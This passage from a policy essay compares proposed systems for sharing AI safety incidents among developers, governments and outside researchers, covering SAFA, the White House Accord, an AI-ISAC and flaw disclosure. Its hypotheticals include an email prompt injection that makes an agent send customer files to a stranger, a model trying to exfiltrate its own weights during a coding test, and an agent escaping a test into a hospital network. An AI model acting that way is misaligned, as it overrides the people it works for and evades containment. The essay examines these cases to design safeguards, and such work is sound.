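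The task force may still give the meetings more substance. It adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science council. The study covers cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and model control and accountability. If the council defined these risks precisely, the signatories could adopt its definitions at one of their regular meetings.

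### The government's own exchanges

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, working with CAISI and the national cyber director's office. The plan gave no deadline, budget or list of members.

Its wording suggests an exchange mainly for the banks, hospitals and power companies that use AI, which the FMF's channel doesn't reach. Suppose a developer learns that a hidden instruction in an email can make its agent send customer files to a stranger. The developer could warn five other developers through the FMF's channel, but a hospital that runs the agent would hear nothing unless the developer told it directly. An AI-ISAC could tell every hospital to disconnect the agent from email until the developer had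 a fix. The 2015 cybersecurity law would probably protect such a warning from lawsuits, as long as Congress keeps renewing the law.

In July 2026 the government added a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. A clearinghouse generally collects reports from many senders, combines those about the same problem and passes them to people who can act on them. To help frontier developers, Gold Eagle would have to accept reports of how a model behaved as well as reports of software flaws, and share the lessons with other developers. California's reporting system accepts reports of model behavior only for a narrow class of incidents, and it doesn't share the lessons with other developers.

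### Flaws that outsiders find

Academics, security researchers and ordinary users also find flaws in AI models, and they often don't know whom to tell. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting system based on software security. A researcher would fill in a standard report that lets the developer reproduce the flaw. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, and would promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow agreed rules. Shared infrastructure would distribute each report to everyone the flaw might affect.

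The last part is the most relevant to developers, because jailbreaks often work on several companies' models. At present, a student who finds one in Claude might report it to Anthropic and not think to tell Google. With a coordinator, the student would send one report, and the coordinator would pass it to every developer whose model might have the same flaw. The coordinator could also record when each company received the report, so a neutral party could see which companies were slow to respond.

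In software security, researchers can press a slow company by publishing the flaw after a deadline, often 90 days. For jailbreaks too dangerous to publish, the coordinator could instead publish how many days each company took and leave out the method. Even with deadlines, outsiders can only report what they can see, and nobody outside OpenAI could have seen its agents' message board in May 2026.

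### The designs compared

| | SAFA (planned) | White House Accord | AI-ISAC (2025 plan) | Outside flaw disclosure (Longpre and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are founding it; others undecided | Six signatories, without Microsoft or Amazon | Critical infrastructure sectors | Any developer and any researcher |
| Information covered | Safety and security incidents, test standards | The company's own controls and audits | Threats to the security of AI systems | Flaws in systems that outsiders can use |
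| Who sets the terms | Its working group so far | Signatories, in regular meetings | Unspecified, with Homeland Security in the lead | A standard report form, plus each developer's policies |
| Legal protection | None of its own | None | The 2015 law, for technical threat data | Developers promise not to sue researchers |
| Government access | No oversight planned; link to CAISI undecided | The task force discusses progress with signatories | Built in | Possible through the coordinator |
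| Funding | Not announced; FINRA relies largely on its members | Each company hires its own auditor | No budget in the plan | Developers run their own programmes; the coordinator would need a funder |
| Sanctions | Not defined | None in law | None in the plan | Publicity |

The Accord and the FMF share only some of their members. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the signing of the Accord but did not sign it, so the Accord lacks two of the FMF's six members, but it includes xAI and Nvidia, which are not in the FMF. Unlike the FMF's agreement, a standard agreed at the Accord's meetings would therefore cover the developer whose model did worst in FAR.AI's tests. But companies could end up with different obligations to different groups of competitors, and a lawyer would have to check which group may see a warning before anyone sent it.

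### One near miss in each system

In the earlier hypothetical near miss, a firewall stops an unreleased model from sending out its own weights during a coding test. Other developers would want to know about this because their coding tests may also give agents access to model weights.

Under the Accord, the company's internal team should notice that the model tried to reach a system in an unexpected way. The team would fix the permissions, the auditor might examine the case months later, and the board committee would read about it. If everyone did their job, the company would be safer, but its competitors would not learn about the incident.

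An AI-ISAC would probably never hear of the event, since there was no outside attacker and no hospital or power company was in danger. Gold Eagle would help only if it accepted reports about a model's own conduct. Flaw disclosure by outsiders would not work, because none had access to the model.

Whether the company would have to report the incident to SAFA depends on how SAFA words its guidelines. If SAFA copied California's deception clause, the company could report nothing, reasoning that the risk of catastrophe had not materially increased because the firewall held. If the guideline covered "any attempt by an agent to move model weights without permission", the company would have to report. SAFA could then send every member a two-sentence notice to check whether agents in coding tests can read the weights and whether a second control would stop a transfer. The notice would not reveal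 the reporting company's model, its score or the wording of the task.

The company might still keep quiet, because only its own staff know what happened, but auditors could detect what it withholds. In the repeated game between two developers, sharing was stable if a developer had at least about a 7% chance of being caught each time it withheld something, or 44% if each warning exposed the sender to lawsuits. If an auditor examines a random tenth of a company's serious alerts and recognises 80% of the events it should have reported, the chance of detection is 8%, which is just enough without the legal exposure. With it, the auditor would have to examine more than half of the alerts. An auditor's access to logs therefore matters more than their formal credentials, and legal protection for warnings would greatly reduce the number of alerts they need to examine.

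### Would SAFA entrench its founders or repeat the FMF?

Cohere's Aidan Gomez objected to a small, commercially aligned group writing the rules, and SAFA's plan closely fits that description. People in the industry also worry that SAFA will become a barrier to entry, especially for open-weight developers, who publish their models' weights for anyone to download.

Even well-meant rules could have this effect. A $2 million audit costs 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 2% for one that takes in $100 million. Rules can also favour one kind of product. If SAFA required every developer to be able to cut off a dangerous user, OpenAI could comply by closing the user's account, but a developer that had published its model's weights couldn't cut off someone who had already downloaded them, however careful it had been before release.

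The founders can answer that SAFA's standards would apply only to models above a level of capability, so most small companies would never need an audit. But SAFA would set that level, which weakens the answer. The founders could make it more convincing by giving smaller developers votes on the threshold, charging fees in proportion to revenue, and sending safety notices to any developer who could keep them secure. Cohere doesn't seem to oppose common standards in general. In November it signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", as did OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories agreed to develop and follow common technical standards.

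The other doubt is whether the industry needs SAFA when the same three companies already helped found the FMF. One person who had worked with the FMF doubted that a new organisation would solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create one in response to public worry. 李 does not name this person, but the FMF's twenty-month wait for a sharing agreement partly supports the remark.

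A new body would add little if it only repeated the FMF's exchange with fewer members. But there is good reason to keep enforcement separate from confidential reporting, as the FAA and NASA do. Members might tell the FMF less if it began to check and penalise them. SAFA could define incidents and qualify auditors while the FMF kept handling confidential warnings. SAFA would then need only enough information to check that a company had sent a warning, and the technical details could stay with the FMF.

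The same reasoning counts against giving SAFA other tasks, even an obvious one such as negotiating the shared capability limits that OpenAI wants. Developers would commit not to cross these limits until they could better understand and monitor their models, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. Agreements to hold back products carry much more antitrust risk than warnings do, and a lawsuit over the limits could make lawyers nervous about everything else SAFA does.

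### Developers outside the group

Meta and many open-weight developers are not expected to be in SAFA's first round of evaluations, though they could come under its standards later if their models reached the threshold. Leaving them out would be a mistake, because they need some warnings earlier than other developers do. If OpenAI learns that its model gives dangerous help with a pathogen, it can add a filter the same day. A developer that has already published its weights can fix only the next version, and people will keep their copies of the old one. Before publishing, it needs to know which tests to run and which training data to leave out.

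Closed-weight developers also have a selfish reason to include open-weight developers. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou and colleagues (2023) used open models to generate jailbreaks automatically and found that many also worked on closed models. Research on the defences of open models can therefore reveal weaknesses in closed ones.

The Paris call includes some companies and governments that the American arrangements leave out. Canada, France and four other countries signed it, along with ten companies including the French developer Mistral. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies agreed to provide early warnings, allow some independent testing and shut down systems that go wrong. It is the only one of these texts with a promise of early warnings, but it is unclear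 how anyone would enforce it. Google, Meta, and the US and Chinese governments have not signed. The British government also wants to use its G20 presidency to gather countries willing to regulate AI, and planned to outline its ideas in December.

Chinese developers belong to neither the FMF nor the Accord, and no account of SAFA mentions them. It would be hard to bring them into the FMF, because some members use its channel to catch Chinese companies that copy their models. A recipient could also use a warning to attack the sender's model, and US export controls may restrict what American companies can send.

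A channel between governments could carry a smaller set of messages. The US announced one for AI incidents on September 25, 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. It would suit accidents that cross the border. If an American agent left a test and entered a Chinese hospital's network, for example, China might take this for a deliberate attack unless someone quickly explained what had happened. The message would need to give the time, the systems affected, what the developer had done to stop the agent, and whom to call. In 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster, governments agreed to notify one another of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries and to share similar basic facts, without exchanging reactor designs.

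Both governments could also use such a channel to report the theft of a dangerous model, if they thought a third party might use the model. It is poorly suited to sharing jailbreaks or the results of capability tests, which each side could use against the other. It would also be slow, because an American developer would first have to tell its own government, which would have to tell Beijing, which would then have to find the right engineers. Publication would be faster for a fault as simple as a test environment with an open internet connection. Anthropic started its own search two days after OpenAI's public post in July, and a Chinese developer could have done the same.
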